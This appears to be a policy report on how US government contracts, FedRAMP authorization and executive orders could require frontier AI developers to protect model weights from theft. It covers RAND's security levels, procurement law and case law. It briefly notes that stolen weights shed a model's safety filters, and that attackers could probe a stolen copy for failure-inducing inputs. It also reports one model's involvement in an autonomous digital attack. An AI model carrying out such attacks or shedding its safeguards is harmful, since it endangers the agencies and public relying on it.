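# Using US government contracts to set security requirements for frontier AI developers

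## What needs protecting, and how does the US government buy AI?

The US government buys artificial intelligence (AI) from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. In 2025 the Department of Defense (also called the Pentagon and, since September 2025, the Department of War) signed agreements with four of them: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The government can attach conditions to its purchases, including security requirements for where the software may run, who may see the government's data and how the supplier protects its own computers. Congress has passed no general law requiring frontier developers to protect their models from theft, so purchasing conditions are one of the few tools the government already has. How effective they can be depends on what could be stolen and how much of the supplier's operations a contract covers.

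### Model weights and other targets

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers called model weights. Training adjusts these numbers, often for months on thousands of specialized chips, until the model's outputs are good enough to use. After that, anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the nonprofit research organization RAND, explained that the weights are an attractive target because they are the end product of everything expensive in AI development: computing power, data and algorithmic improvements. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. These figures are old, but what matters here is the gap between the cost of making a model and the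 cost of using one. A thief would also need the architecture, the design of the model before training, but might infer it from the weights themselves. The theft would not give the thief the ability to build the next model, so a stolen copy loses value as the developer releases newer ones.

Theft also removes many of a model's safeguards, because developers run them as separate software around the weights. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's own assessment. Fable 5 ships with broader filters that block dangerous requests. Anyone who copied its weights would therefore also have the less restricted model. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, warned that the Chinese Communist Party could rapidly adapt stolen American models for its own purposes.

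RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. A Meta language model leaked in 2023, and the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed in early 2024 that one of its models had leaked. Mistral blamed an employee of an early customer. Neither leak is known to have involved a state attacker, meaning a hacking or espionage operation with the resources of a major government.

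Frontier models take up terabytes, which makes them slower to steal if the developer limits how fast data can leave its network. Two terabytes would take about 18 days to pass through a connection capped at 10 megabits per second, which gives a security team time to notice. But a commercial model has to sit on servers that answer customer requests all day. CSET considered protecting a model under heavy use by untrusted users a hard technical problem, and thought that even developing the option to secure some weights against state attackers could take years.

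Checkpoints, source code and training methods are worth stealing as well as the finished weights. Checkpoints are intermediate copies of the weights, saved so that a crash does not ruin a training run, and a late one may be nearly as good as the final model. RAND listed less secure extra copies of sensitive data among the routes an attacker could use. Source code and training methods help a rival build its own models, and they are harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that some methods fit into a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Its main remedy is compartmentalization, which limits each employee to the part of the work they need to know. Few commercial research groups would willingly accept the isolated facilities, intensive vetting and restrictions on travel and remote work that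 the paper says a developer could need against the strongest states.

### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of weight theft uses a scale RAND published in 2024. It pairs five security levels (SL1 to SL5) with five tiers of attacker. A developer at a given level should be able to stop attackers in the matching tier and below.

| Security level | Attacker tier it should stop | Typical attackers |
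|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers |
| SL2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | Individual professional hackers, untargeted attacks |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Criminal groups, terrorists, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Foreign intelligence services in their routine work |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

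To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry and compiled 38 methods of attack, from password guessing to bribery to armed break-ins. It then estimated which tiers of attacker could carry out each method and placed the matching defense at the lowest level where the threat was realistic. Eight of the 38 methods were probably out of reach for the bottom three tiers but feasible for one or both of the top two. Moving from SL3 to SL4 therefore requires some defenses that a developer would not need against criminals alone.

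The evidence behind the upper levels is weaker than the evidence behind the lower ones. RAND's experts agreed far more about what criminals can do than about what states can do, and many of the national security experts said that most highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. SL4 and SL5 are best read as informed judgments about how much security would be enough. Work on turning SL5 into concrete requirements for data centers is recent, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first revision.

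Developers do not claim to be near the top of the security level (SL) scale. On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews that found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relayed that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. These are anonymous accounts of unpublished reviews, but for Anthropic they agree with the company's own written statements.

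Anthropic uses its own scale, whose AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described ASL-3 security as protection against most attackers outside governments. It explicitly excluded insiders with lasting access to systems that handle the weights, and state programs that target the company with novel attacks. The controls it listed include caps on outgoing data, a second employee's approval for access to weights, and hardware login keys. By August the exclusion still stood, and Anthropic added that no frontier developer could currently stop such attackers, according to ai.rud.is.

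Anthropic has not promised to close the gap by itself either. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July, the company plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and fund ambitious security research. It includes security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" only among its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to follow unilaterally. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company reasons that a developer bound by costly measures that its competitors skip might fall behind, with bad results for safety. Whatever its motive, Anthropic regards state-level security as something that everyone should adopt together, which a voluntary policy cannot bring about.

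Other developers' policies are harder to compare. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found provisions on weight security in 11 developers' policies. Such provisions can call for any level of security on the scale, so the count indicates little more than a shared concern.

Security improved during 2026. From April, Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems containing weights, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In late November it delayed its next frontier model by six weeks, partly to develop new protections, and its chief executive said the delay could grow (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest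 frontier model to address security*). Developers have also begun hiring from US intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). The December reviews came after most of this work and still put both companies around SL3.

### Four ways to buy a frontier model

A federal agency can obtain a frontier model in four main ways. The choice matters for security because it determines whether the developer itself has any obligations to the government.

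The most familiar route is a contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government-wide rules for federal contracts, which the Pentagon supplements with its own rules, the DFARS. Under such a contract, the developer sells directly to the agency and accepts the standard clauses for that type of purchase, including some on cybersecurity. For commercial products, a category that covers most AI subscriptions, the rules prescribe fewer clauses and generally favor the terms the seller offers other customers.

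An other transaction agreement is a Pentagon agreement, often for a prototype, that is exempt from most FAR and DFARS rules. Congress created this option to attract companies that would not accept ordinary defense contracting. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 agreements took this form. The two sides negotiate the terms, so they can include almost any security condition that both will accept. But few standard clauses apply automatically, so a condition that nobody asks for will usually be missing. If the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can in some circumstances move to a production agreement without a new competition.

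Many agencies buy AI through a cloud provider that already holds a government contract, or through a reseller that handles software licenses for many companies, and never sign a contract with the developer. Anthropic's February 2026 report lists Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, alongside the company's own direct service, as places where customers can use its main models. In such a purchase, the cloud provider or reseller answers to the government. The developer's duties come from its private agreement with that company, and the agency may never see that agreement. A cloud provider also runs the servers that hold the model weights, so it controls part of their security.

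In the remaining case, the developer is a subcontractor. A defense or software company wins the main contract and builds the agency a system that includes the developer's frontier model. The government has no contract with the developer, so it depends on flow-down, which means requiring the main contractor to pass certain terms on to its subcontractors. A security clause without flow-down language binds only the main contractor.

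### Who decides what

Authority over these purchases is spread across several offices, and none of them ordinarily has charge of a developer's security as a whole.

A contracting officer has the legal power to sign, change and end a FAR contract, and an agreements officer does the same job for other transaction agreements. Technical requirements usually come from the program office that wants the product, so a security condition beyond the standard clauses generally needs a supporter in that office.

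After an agency signs a contract for a system, a senior official must still issue an authorization to operate, a written acceptance of the risk of running that system, before anyone can switch it on. The official reviews the components inside the authorization boundary, which marks what the security assessment covers. These include the servers that answer the agency's requests, but normally not the cluster where the developer trains its next model. The official can refuse a system that the agency has already paid for, but this power covers only that system.

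The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office promotes the use of AI across the military and made the 2025 awards. On the civilian side, the General Services Administration negotiates government-wide deals that agencies can use, and it houses FedRAMP, the program that assesses cloud services for civilian agencies. The intelligence agencies buy for themselves, often under classified contracts, and their own officials authorize systems. A developer that sells to all these customers may face several sets of security terms, each written for one buyer's needs.

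### Three things a security rule can protect

A developer may meet federal security requirements and still have models that are vulnerable to theft, depending on which of three things the requirements protect.

One thing to protect is the government's data, meaning the documents that officials upload, the questions they ask and the answers they receive. Some of this is controlled unclassified information (CUI), which rules require its holders to protect. Such requirements apply to the systems that handle the information. If a developer keeps government data off its research network, the requirements generally don't apply to that network, even if it stores the weights of the developer's best model.

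Another is the delivered system, the copy of the model that the government uses, along with the servers, software and accounts around it. Rules about the delivered system can protect the weights, sometimes very strictly, but only in that copy.

The broadest thing a rule could protect is the developer's whole company, including its training clusters, checkpoints, research code, commercial servers, staff and unreleased models. A rule has to cover all of these to keep a state attacker from getting the weights through a part left unprotected.

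Claude Gov, Anthropic's government product, illustrates the difference. It is a version of Claude with extra training for national security work, so that it refuses fewer legitimate requests. According to Anthropic's February 2026 report, it runs on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, and every user needs at least a Secret clearance and must work inside an accredited network. The most capable model it was built on at the time was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic also sold to the public. A spy who could not get into the Top Secret cloud could try to steal a commercial copy instead and would miss little except the extra training. The best target may be a model that is not for sale, which a rule limited to delivered systems would not cover. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed a model that is for internal use only and somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic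 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that report, thought the model's theft would be extremely bad.

The same divide appears in proposals for new rules. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a later RAND study, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared a security regime created by Congress with a program that would authorize developers for federal use. The federal-use program's requirements would rise with the sensitivity of the data and the impact of the use. They listed protection against state attackers as a goal only for the regime created by Congress. They expected the federal-use program to achieve a medium level of security, partly because strict terms could drive developers away and developers that sell nothing to the government would not have to comply.

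## How can purchasing terms impose security without a new law?

The federal government can set conditions on what it buys without having regulatory power over the seller. In Perkins v. Lukens Steel (1940), the Supreme Court held that the government, like any private buyer, may decide whom it deals with and on what terms. A frontier developer that dislikes a security condition can turn down the sale. The law does limit who in the government may set such conditions and how far the conditions may reach into business unrelated to the sale.

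### Three routes to a requirement

In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, described three ways a federal preference can become a requirement. She was writing about a June 2026 executive order that invited developers to submit their most capable models for government evaluation and disclaimed any power to license them. She argued that purchasing could make participation compulsory anyway. The government could use the same routes to require developers to protect model weights.

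One option still requires a new law, but a narrower one than a general duty on developers. Congress can regulate what agencies buy and leave all other purchases alone. Tillipman's model is Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors that wanted federal sales had to document that their products conformed, and other public bodies and large companies then began asking for the same documents. Vendors found it cheaper to build accessibility into every copy than to maintain separate federal and commercial versions, so the rule also changed the products available to other buyers.

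Section 508 is an imperfect model for weight security. Accessibility is built into the product, so every customer who buys it benefits. Guards and locks protect only the servers they surround, so those around Claude Gov do not protect Anthropic's research cluster. A security statute modeled on Section 508 would have to cover the developer's other copies of the weights explicitly, because market pressure probably would not lead the developer to secure them.

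The executive branch can also act on its own. The president signs an order, and the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agency spending and management, issues a memorandum with instructions for carrying it out. Officials then amend the FAR or its agency supplements. If that is too slow, they can issue a deviation, an authorized departure from the FAR for a class of contracts, and use new terms before amending the regulation. Morgan Lewis' *GovCon Update* (2026), a law firm bulletin, reported one such deviation in April 2026, issued to carry out an executive order.

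The least formal route needs no order. An agency can put a security preference into a solicitation, the document that invites companies to make offers. A contracting officer can weigh security when deciding whether a company is "responsible", meaning capable of performing the contract. A main contractor can demand the same commitments from its suppliers. Axios' *AI+ Government* observed that the Pentagon is the government's biggest technology buyer and that its contract requirements can become de facto rules elsewhere. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Tillipman called this way of governing "flexible yet profoundly inadequate". Her main complaint is the lack of public control, since outsiders see only fragments of the terms and have little chance to challenge them.

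### The floor and the advantage

An agency usually builds a security preference into a purchase in one of two ways. A floor is a condition that a company must meet to win the contract. An evaluation advantage, which Tillipman calls a discriminator, leaves every company eligible but gives a better technical rating, or a lower risk rating, to those that meet the condition. For example, an agency could refuse any offer from a developer without an independent finding of SL3 security, or it could consider all offers and score that developer lower.

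Tillipman thinks giving higher-rated bidders an advantage is often more powerful at first than setting a minimum, because suppliers change their behavior before anyone announces a mandate. Companies compete for the higher rating, and once most of them have earned it, the agency can make it the minimum without losing many bidders. In Tillipman's account, FedRAMP followed a similar path. It began as budget-office guidance, became a practical condition of selling cloud services to the government, and was finally written into statute.

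Purchasing terms may still fail to impose security. Industry resistance narrowed CMMC, the Pentagon's scheme for checking contractors' cybersecurity, and slowed it for years. Scoring bidders higher for better security also works only if they could lose the contract without it. When the Pentagon buys from four frontier developers at once, as it did in 2025, a company that expects an award either way has little reason to seek a higher score.

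### How an order became a condition of payment

The executive route can work quickly, as a recent rule about political neutrality shows. President Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" on July 23, 2025. On December 11, the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-26-04, based on two principles for large language models, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. According to the law firm McCarter & English (2026), agencies had to write these principles into new contracts, add them to existing contracts where practicable before extending those contracts, and update their own purchasing policies by March 11, 2026.

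The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, took effect on May 8 and included a clause for them to insert in contracts. The requirement became binding contract language nine and a half months after the president's signature, without a vote in Congress.

The clause makes compliance a material requirement of the contract, and the government has no duty to accept or pay for the work without it. If the department finds a serious failure, it can send written notice with a deadline. The contractor must then submit a corrective plan and carry it out at its own expense. If the contractor misses the deadline, the department can withhold payment for the affected work, stop using particular functions, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or pursue termination. The clause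 also binds subcontractors at every tier.

Some of its terms cover how a developer builds and changes its models. The contractor must give advance written notice of material changes to a model's architecture, training data or safety policies if they are likely to affect the accuracy, neutrality or safety of the answers the government receives. It must also describe, on request, how it tested the model against attack before release. The department could use similar terms for security. For example, it could require advance notice of a change in where the weights are stored, or set a deadline for fixing a weakness in access controls.

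For now, the clause contains little on security beyond a call for documentation to describe "relevant security controls." The accompanying letter adds general duties, such as keeping audit logs, securing data pipelines and complying with FedRAMP where it applies. Neither document requires a developer to protect its weights from theft. The letter also exempts national security systems, which include classified systems, and management and operating contracts, under which outside organizations run most of the department's national laboratories. Those exemptions leave out some of the users to whom model theft would matter most.

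### What gives a term force

Termination is the most obvious penalty, but a developer with large commercial revenue may not fear losing one contract. Exclusion from future business is more serious. Officials can debar a company from federal contracts for a set period or remove it as a supply chain risk. The Pentagon applied that label to Anthropic in February 2026, and a court later temporarily blocked it.

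A company that falsely certifies that it meets a contract's security requirements can owe more than the contract was worth. The False Claims Act makes a company liable if it knowingly asks the government for money on the basis of a false statement that matters to the payment. Reckless disregard for the truth counts as knowledge. The company can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. Private citizens, often employees, can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered.

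If a developer certifies that no single employee can copy its weights, but an engineer there knows that dozens can, each invoice could become a false claim, and the engineer would have a financial reason to report it. This matters for weight security because employees work inside the developer's network every day, while government inspectors rarely see it.

The word "material" in the Department of Energy clause helps the government bring a False Claims Act case, but the Supreme Court held in Universal Health Services v. Escobar (2016) that such a label is relevant evidence, not proof. If officials know of a violation and keep paying, a court may conclude that the term was not material. The Act also punishes only false claims, and a developer that truthfully reports poor security has not made one. A promise of "reasonable" protection is hard to prove false, so a precise security term is far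 easier to enforce than a general one.

The same threat extends to suppliers with no government contract of their own. A flow-down clause can expressly pass duties on to them. Even without one, Tillipman points out, a main contractor that certifies compliance risks liability if a failure at its AI supplier makes the certificate false. The contractor therefore has good reason to require incident reporting, cooperation with audits and separation of government data in its agreement with that supplier.

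Agencies already use these penalties together. Contractors that violate a March 2026 order against what the administration calls discriminatory diversity programs risk contract termination, False Claims Act liability and debarment, according to Arnold & Porter's *Federal Contractors Face New Compliance Risks, Litigation Possibilities Under DEI Executive Order* (2026).

### How far the president's purchasing power reaches

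An agency that negotiates a security term for its own purchase relies on its own authority to buy. A president who wants the same term in every agency's contracts needs a broader source of power, and usually cites the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, known as the Procurement Act. The act lets the president set policies that he "considers necessary to carry out" its provisions. Its stated purpose is an "economical and efficient system" of federal purchasing, and courts disagree about how much that purpose adds to the president's power.

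The generous reading comes from the D.C. Circuit's decision in *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Kahn* (1979). In 1978 President Carter had set voluntary wage and price standards for the whole economy to curb inflation, and told agencies to require their contractors to certify compliance. Under the rules for contracts above $5 million, a company that broke the standards could lose its contract and its eligibility for new ones. Officials expected the program to cover about $50 billion of purchases. Labor unions sued and lost. The D.C. Circuit is a federal appeals court, so its rulings bind only the lower courts beneath it.

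The judges in Kahn asked whether there was a "sufficiently close nexus" between the condition and economy or efficiency in purchasing. They found one, because lower inflation would mean lower prices for the government. They warned that they were not giving the president a "blank check", but they rejected the argument that the program was really compulsory, reasoning that nobody has a right to a government contract.

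Later judges applied the test leniently. In 2003 the D.C. Circuit upheld an order requiring contractors to post notices about workers' rights over union dues, on the theory that informed workers are more productive. In 2009 a trial court in Maryland upheld an order requiring contractors to use a federal electronic system to check employees' eligibility to work, as the Fifth Circuit recounted in *State of Louisiana v. Biden* (2022). The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose* (2012) concluded that courts generally uphold orders with the required link.

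A security order would pass this test easily. An agency that buys a model to gain an advantage gets less for its money if a rival government steals that model, and replacing a compromised system is expensive. The link between security and the value the agency receives is at least as direct as the link between a poster about union dues and the price of a federal contract.

An executive order that contradicts another statute is invalid even if it is linked to efficiency. In 1995 President Clinton barred agencies from contracting with employers that permanently replaced lawfully striking workers. A Department of Justice legal opinion relied on the broad reading of presidential power in Kahn to defend the order. The D.C. Circuit struck it down in *Chamber of Commerce of U.S. v. Reich* (1996) because it conflicted with the National Labor Relations Act, the main federal law on unions and strikes.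 According to the court's later opinion on rehearing, published by FindLaw, the government had conceded that a president could not use purchasing in a way that conflicts with a prohibition in another law. A security order would run the same risk if it required developers to screen or dismiss staff in ways that employment law forbids.

### The vaccine rulings

In September 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to add a clause to contracts requiring contractors to follow guidance that included vaccinating their employees against Covid-19. Federal contractors employ about a fifth of the American workforce. States sued, and three appeals courts upheld preliminary injunctions against the rule, which means they thought the challengers were likely to win. Each court gave a different main reason, and the differences matter for security terms.

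In the Eleventh Circuit's *State of Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), Judge Britt Grant reasoned that the president can only direct agencies to use powers they already have. By statute, an agency may impose restrictive conditions only to the extent that it needs them or another law authorizes them. She wrote that this limit allows conditions suited to a particular project but not a health rule for every contractor's staff. Unnecessary conditions also shut out capable bidders, who can challenge them as unduly restrictive of competition. Grant added that Congress legislates explicitly when it wants to pursue broader goals through purchasing. Among other examples, she cited a 2018 law that she described as letting agencies turn away companies that fail certain cybersecurity qualifications.

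The Sixth Circuit's reading of the Procurement Act in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Biden* (2023) would make a security order harder to justify. The court rejected the reasoning of *Kahn* outright and read the Act as letting a president make the government's contracting more efficient, but not the contractors themselves. Under that reading, an order based on the claim that better security makes developers more reliable suppliers would look like an attempt to improve the contractor.

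The Fifth Circuit left the nexus test undecided and relied on the major questions doctrine, under which judges expect Congress to speak clearly before the executive claims powers of vast economic and political significance. It also distinguished the vaccine rule from earlier orders because the rule governed employees' own medical decisions, with effects that continued after work, rather than how employers behaved.

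Presidents kept some control over how contractors run their businesses after these rulings. In a later case over project labor agreements, which are contracts with unions that cover a whole construction project, the Eleventh Circuit sided with the government. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins 11th Cir. Case Defending Biden Project Labor Rule* quoted Judge Pryor's finding that the order was closely linked to the ordinary management of labor. So a circuit that rejected an order about the health of contractors' workers can still uphold one about how contractors do the government's work.

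A significant purchasing rule also generally cannot take effect until 60 days after the government publishes it for comment, unless urgent and compelling circumstances make that impracticable. In the Louisiana case, the trial court found no such urgency behind the vaccine rule. Officials who used deviations to add a security clause to contracts quickly could face the same objection, although evidence of an active foreign theft campaign would give them a stronger case for urgency.

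### Conditions that reach beyond the purchase

The Constitution adds a limit that binds Congress as well as the president. In Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International (2013), the Supreme Court considered a law that required organizations to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution to receive grants for fighting HIV and AIDS abroad. The Court held that this condition violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The government may decide what its money pays for and insist that recipients spend it accordingly, but it may not use the money to control what they say outside the funded program.

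The doctrine applies only when a condition burdens a constitutional right, so it is not a general rule against conditions on a company's other business. A developer has no constitutional right to leave its servers poorly guarded. Requiring two people to approve any copying of model weights regulates conduct, even when the requirement covers systems the government doesn't use. But a ban on publishing research that the developer funded itself would regulate speech, and the 2013 ruling would give the developer a strong argument against it.

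Litigation over diversity programs is now testing both limits. A complaint filed in Maryland against the March 2026 contractor order argues that the order violates the First Amendment and exceeds the Procurement Act, according to Proskauer's *Trump Order Prohibiting Contractors’ “Racially Discriminatory DEI Activities” Challenged in Federal Lawsuit* (2026). In a case about earlier orders, the Fourth Circuit lifted an injunction that had stopped agencies from demanding certifications under threat of False Claims Act liability. Potomac Law's *Fourth Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction on Anti DEI Executive Orders* stressed that this ruling was narrow, because the court considered only whether the orders were invalid on their face. A company could still object to how an agency applied them.

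### Which security terms would survive?

None of these cases concerned the theft of AI models, so applying them to weight security is a matter of inference.

| Security term | Legal footing | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Protect government data and the delivered copy of the model | Strong | It meets the buying agency's own need on a particular project |
| Protect every copy of the model that the agency uses | Fairly strong | A copy stolen elsewhere can endanger the agency's system |
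| Protect unreleased models that the agency does not buy | Doubtful without a statute | The connection to the purchase is thin |
| Apply one company-wide standard to all federal AI suppliers by presidential order | Unsettled | Kahn supports it, but the vaccine rulings point the other way |
| Restrict employees' private travel or contacts | Doubtful without a statute | It governs employees' lives outside work |
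| Ban publication of privately funded research | Doubtful even with a statute | It restricts speech outside the purchase |

The case for protecting every copy of a purchased model is that a stolen commercial copy can help a spy attack the government's version. If both versions have the same weights, the spy can study the stolen one at leisure, find inputs that make it fail and use them against the agency. An agency that records this reasoning in its solicitation has tied the condition to its own need, as the law requires under Judge Grant's reading. The Pentagon buys under separate statutes, but they contain a parallel limit on restrictive conditions.

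That argument is weaker for a model the agency has not bought. Officials could say that they expect to buy the next model and want it to arrive intact. A court might accept this for a successor named in the contract, but it would have more trouble accepting it for every experiment on a developer's research cluster, where security may be needed most.

A presidential order to all AI suppliers would differ from the vaccine rule in two ways that favor the government. It would govern how companies protect equipment and files, which is closer to ordinary business management than a medical decision. If it covered only frontier developers, it would also directly affect a handful of companies rather than a fifth of the workforce. A challenger could reply that these few companies matter enormously to the economy, and that Congress should decide whether to impose a security standard costly enough to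 stop state attackers. The outcome could well depend on which circuit heard the case.

Congress could remove most of this doubt by authorizing the terms, since the Procurement Act rulings depend on what Congress has already allowed. The Pentagon could avoid some of the doubt without Congress by using an other transaction agreement, because the developer would have negotiated and accepted the company-wide security term as part of a specific deal. The Constitution would still limit what the Pentagon could ask for.

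A legal defect matters in practice only if somebody sues, and companies that want federal business usually negotiate terms instead of leaving, as Tillipman observes. The Sixth and Eleventh Circuits also narrowed the vaccine injunctions, and the Sixth limited protection to the parties in the case. If one frontier developer won a similar order against a security clause, its competitors could still be bound by the clauses in their own contracts.

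## What does FedRAMP authorization make an AI developer secure?

A frontier developer that wants to sell a chat service to civilian agencies usually has to meet FedRAMP's requirements before any AI-specific contract terms. These requirements protect the agency's data. They also provide some security for the servers that handle this data, and therefore for one copy of the model weights, which is on those servers.

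### How authorization works

FedRAMP lets agencies share the work of checking a cloud service. Under the FedRAMP Authorization Act of 2022, which wrote the program into law, an authorization certifies that a service has completed FedRAMP's process. Each agency must still issue its own authorization to operate before using the service. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, far too many people mistook the program's approval for a blanket acceptance of risk across the government. FedRAMP therefore now calls its approval a "certification", although the term in the law is still "authorization".

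The traditional levels, Low, Moderate and High, come from a federal standard based on how much harm would follow if outsiders read the agency's data, somebody altered it, or officials lost access to it. For each level, FedRAMP selects safeguards from SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The High level has more than 400, FedScoop reported. In July 2026 the three levels became Classes B, C and D, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) describes a new Class A for companies that plan to qualify for a higher class later.

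Unlike RAND's security levels, FedRAMP's levels don't depend on the strength of the attacker. A High authorization means that an assessor checked a long list of safeguards around sensitive data, but it doesn't establish that the service could withstand a state attacker. Nobody has to estimate the model's value to a foreign government before choosing the level.

To gain authorization, the provider identifies which parts of its operation the assessment must cover and documents how it protects them. An independent assessor recognized by FedRAMP usually tests those claims, and FedRAMP makes the final assessment. Afterwards the provider reports regularly to its agency customers and undergoes another independent assessment each year. FedRAMP calls this stage ongoing certification (formerly continuous monitoring), and a provider that fails to keep it up loses its certification.

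The provider also chooses and pays the assessor, which Dudley (2026) called a conflict of interest in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*. FedRAMP's own review should catch what a lenient assessor misses, but Dudley and Burke (2026) found in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* that FedRAMP had approved a major Microsoft product even though FedRAMP's reviewers could not vouch for its security.

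### What 20x and the AI priority track changed

The General Services Administration (GSA) announced a redesign called FedRAMP 20x in March 2025. Under the older process, Rev5, a provider mainly documents its security plans. It has also traditionally needed an agency sponsor, which is hard to find for a product that agencies cannot yet use. FedRAMP 20x relies mainly on measured results and requires no sponsor. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 applications on June 11, 2027, and existing Rev5 certifications will last until at least the end of 2028.

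The measurements follow a list of outcomes called Key Security Indicators, each of which FedRAMP maps to controls in the NIST catalog. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) includes logging and monitoring every modification to the service and, wherever reasonable, making changes by deploying a new version from a controlled source instead of editing a running machine. Both would help a developer notice if somebody swapped the weights on a production server, but they have little to do with theft of the weights, because copying a file doesn't modify the service.

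In its 2026 rules, FedRAMP also removed most of the specific values it had set within the NIST controls, such as how often a provider must run a given check. It now expects providers to choose their own values and compete on quality. Two services in the same class can therefore differ considerably, so an agency has to read a provider's security record to find out what security the service provides.

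On August 18, 2025, FedRAMP opened a faster route to authorization for conversational AI services meant for routine use by federal workers (FedRAMP 2025). To qualify, a service needed business features such as single sign-on and role-based access, a place on GSA's main contract schedule, and either demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers. It also had to be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months of acceptance.

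The remaining criterion, separation of customer data, is the only one that concerns a model's contents. If a provider trains a model on an agency's data, what the model learns must stay in that agency's environment unless the agency agrees otherwise. This protects the agency's secrets from the developer and its other customers. FedRAMP set no condition on how the developer protects the underlying model from theft, although it was choosing which AI companies to help first and had wide discretion over what to require.

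### Which products have authorization?

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered agencies a year of access to their models for $1. FedScoop pointed out that neither company had a FedRAMP authorization of its own at the time, and neither did xAI. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform, which lets agencies build its models into their own software, had received FedRAMP authorization at the Moderate level through a 20x pilot. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reports that in November the AI search company Perplexity became the first company to reach the same level (Class C) through the full 20x process.

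Google also went through 20x directly, and FedRAMP's *Gemini for Government* listing shows a Low certification dated January 21, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude for government* page, the company's government app instead runs inside a High environment belonging to Palantir, a data analysis company with many federal contracts, and agencies can also reach Claude at the High level through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Anthropic's own commercial services have no authorization yet. xAI sought a High authorization for Grok in April 2026 with the Department of Agriculture as its sponsor, and the application still appears to be in process on FedRAMP's public Marketplace. The table's High level for OpenAI's models on Microsoft's government cloud comes from Precision Federal (2026), a consultancy.

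| Developer | Product | FedRAMP level | Whose authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform | Moderate | OpenAI's |
| OpenAI | Models on Azure Government | High | Microsoft's |
| Google | Gemini for Government | Low | Google's |
| Anthropic | Claude for Government | High | Palantir's |
| Anthropic | Claude on Amazon Bedrock in GovCloud | High | Amazon's |
| Anthropic | Claude on Google Vertex AI with Assured Workloads | High | Google's |
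| Anthropic | Claude Enterprise | None; Moderate in process | Would be Anthropic's |
| Anthropic | Claude API sold by Anthropic | None | None |
| xAI | Grok Enterprise for Government | None; seeking High | Would be xAI's |

The table's last column matters more for weight security than the authorization level does. Every High authorization in the table covers a system that a cloud or software company runs. Anthropic says that AI models are "software components, not cloud services," so they take on the status of the cloud they run in. An agency can therefore send Claude its most sensitive unclassified data even if no FedRAMP assessor has examined the network where Anthropic trains Claude. OpenAI's authorization is at a lower level, but its assessment covers more of the developer's own operations, because OpenAI is the provider and has to account for its own staff and systems.

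FedRAMP also authorizes a service, and the model inside it can change. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 in its authorized environment in April. According to *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026), the newer GPT-5.6 models were there too by August, weeks after one of them was involved in an autonomous digital attack. FedRAMP requires an in-depth assessment only for "transformative" changes, which bring substantial new security risks, and its definitions don't specify whether a more capable model counts as one. Amazon is stricter in its government cloud, where it authorizes each Claude model separately. In either case, the required security level stays the same because it depends on the agency's data. A state attacker would want the new model more than the old one, but the process doesn't require stronger protection for its weights.

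### Drawing the boundary around a chat service

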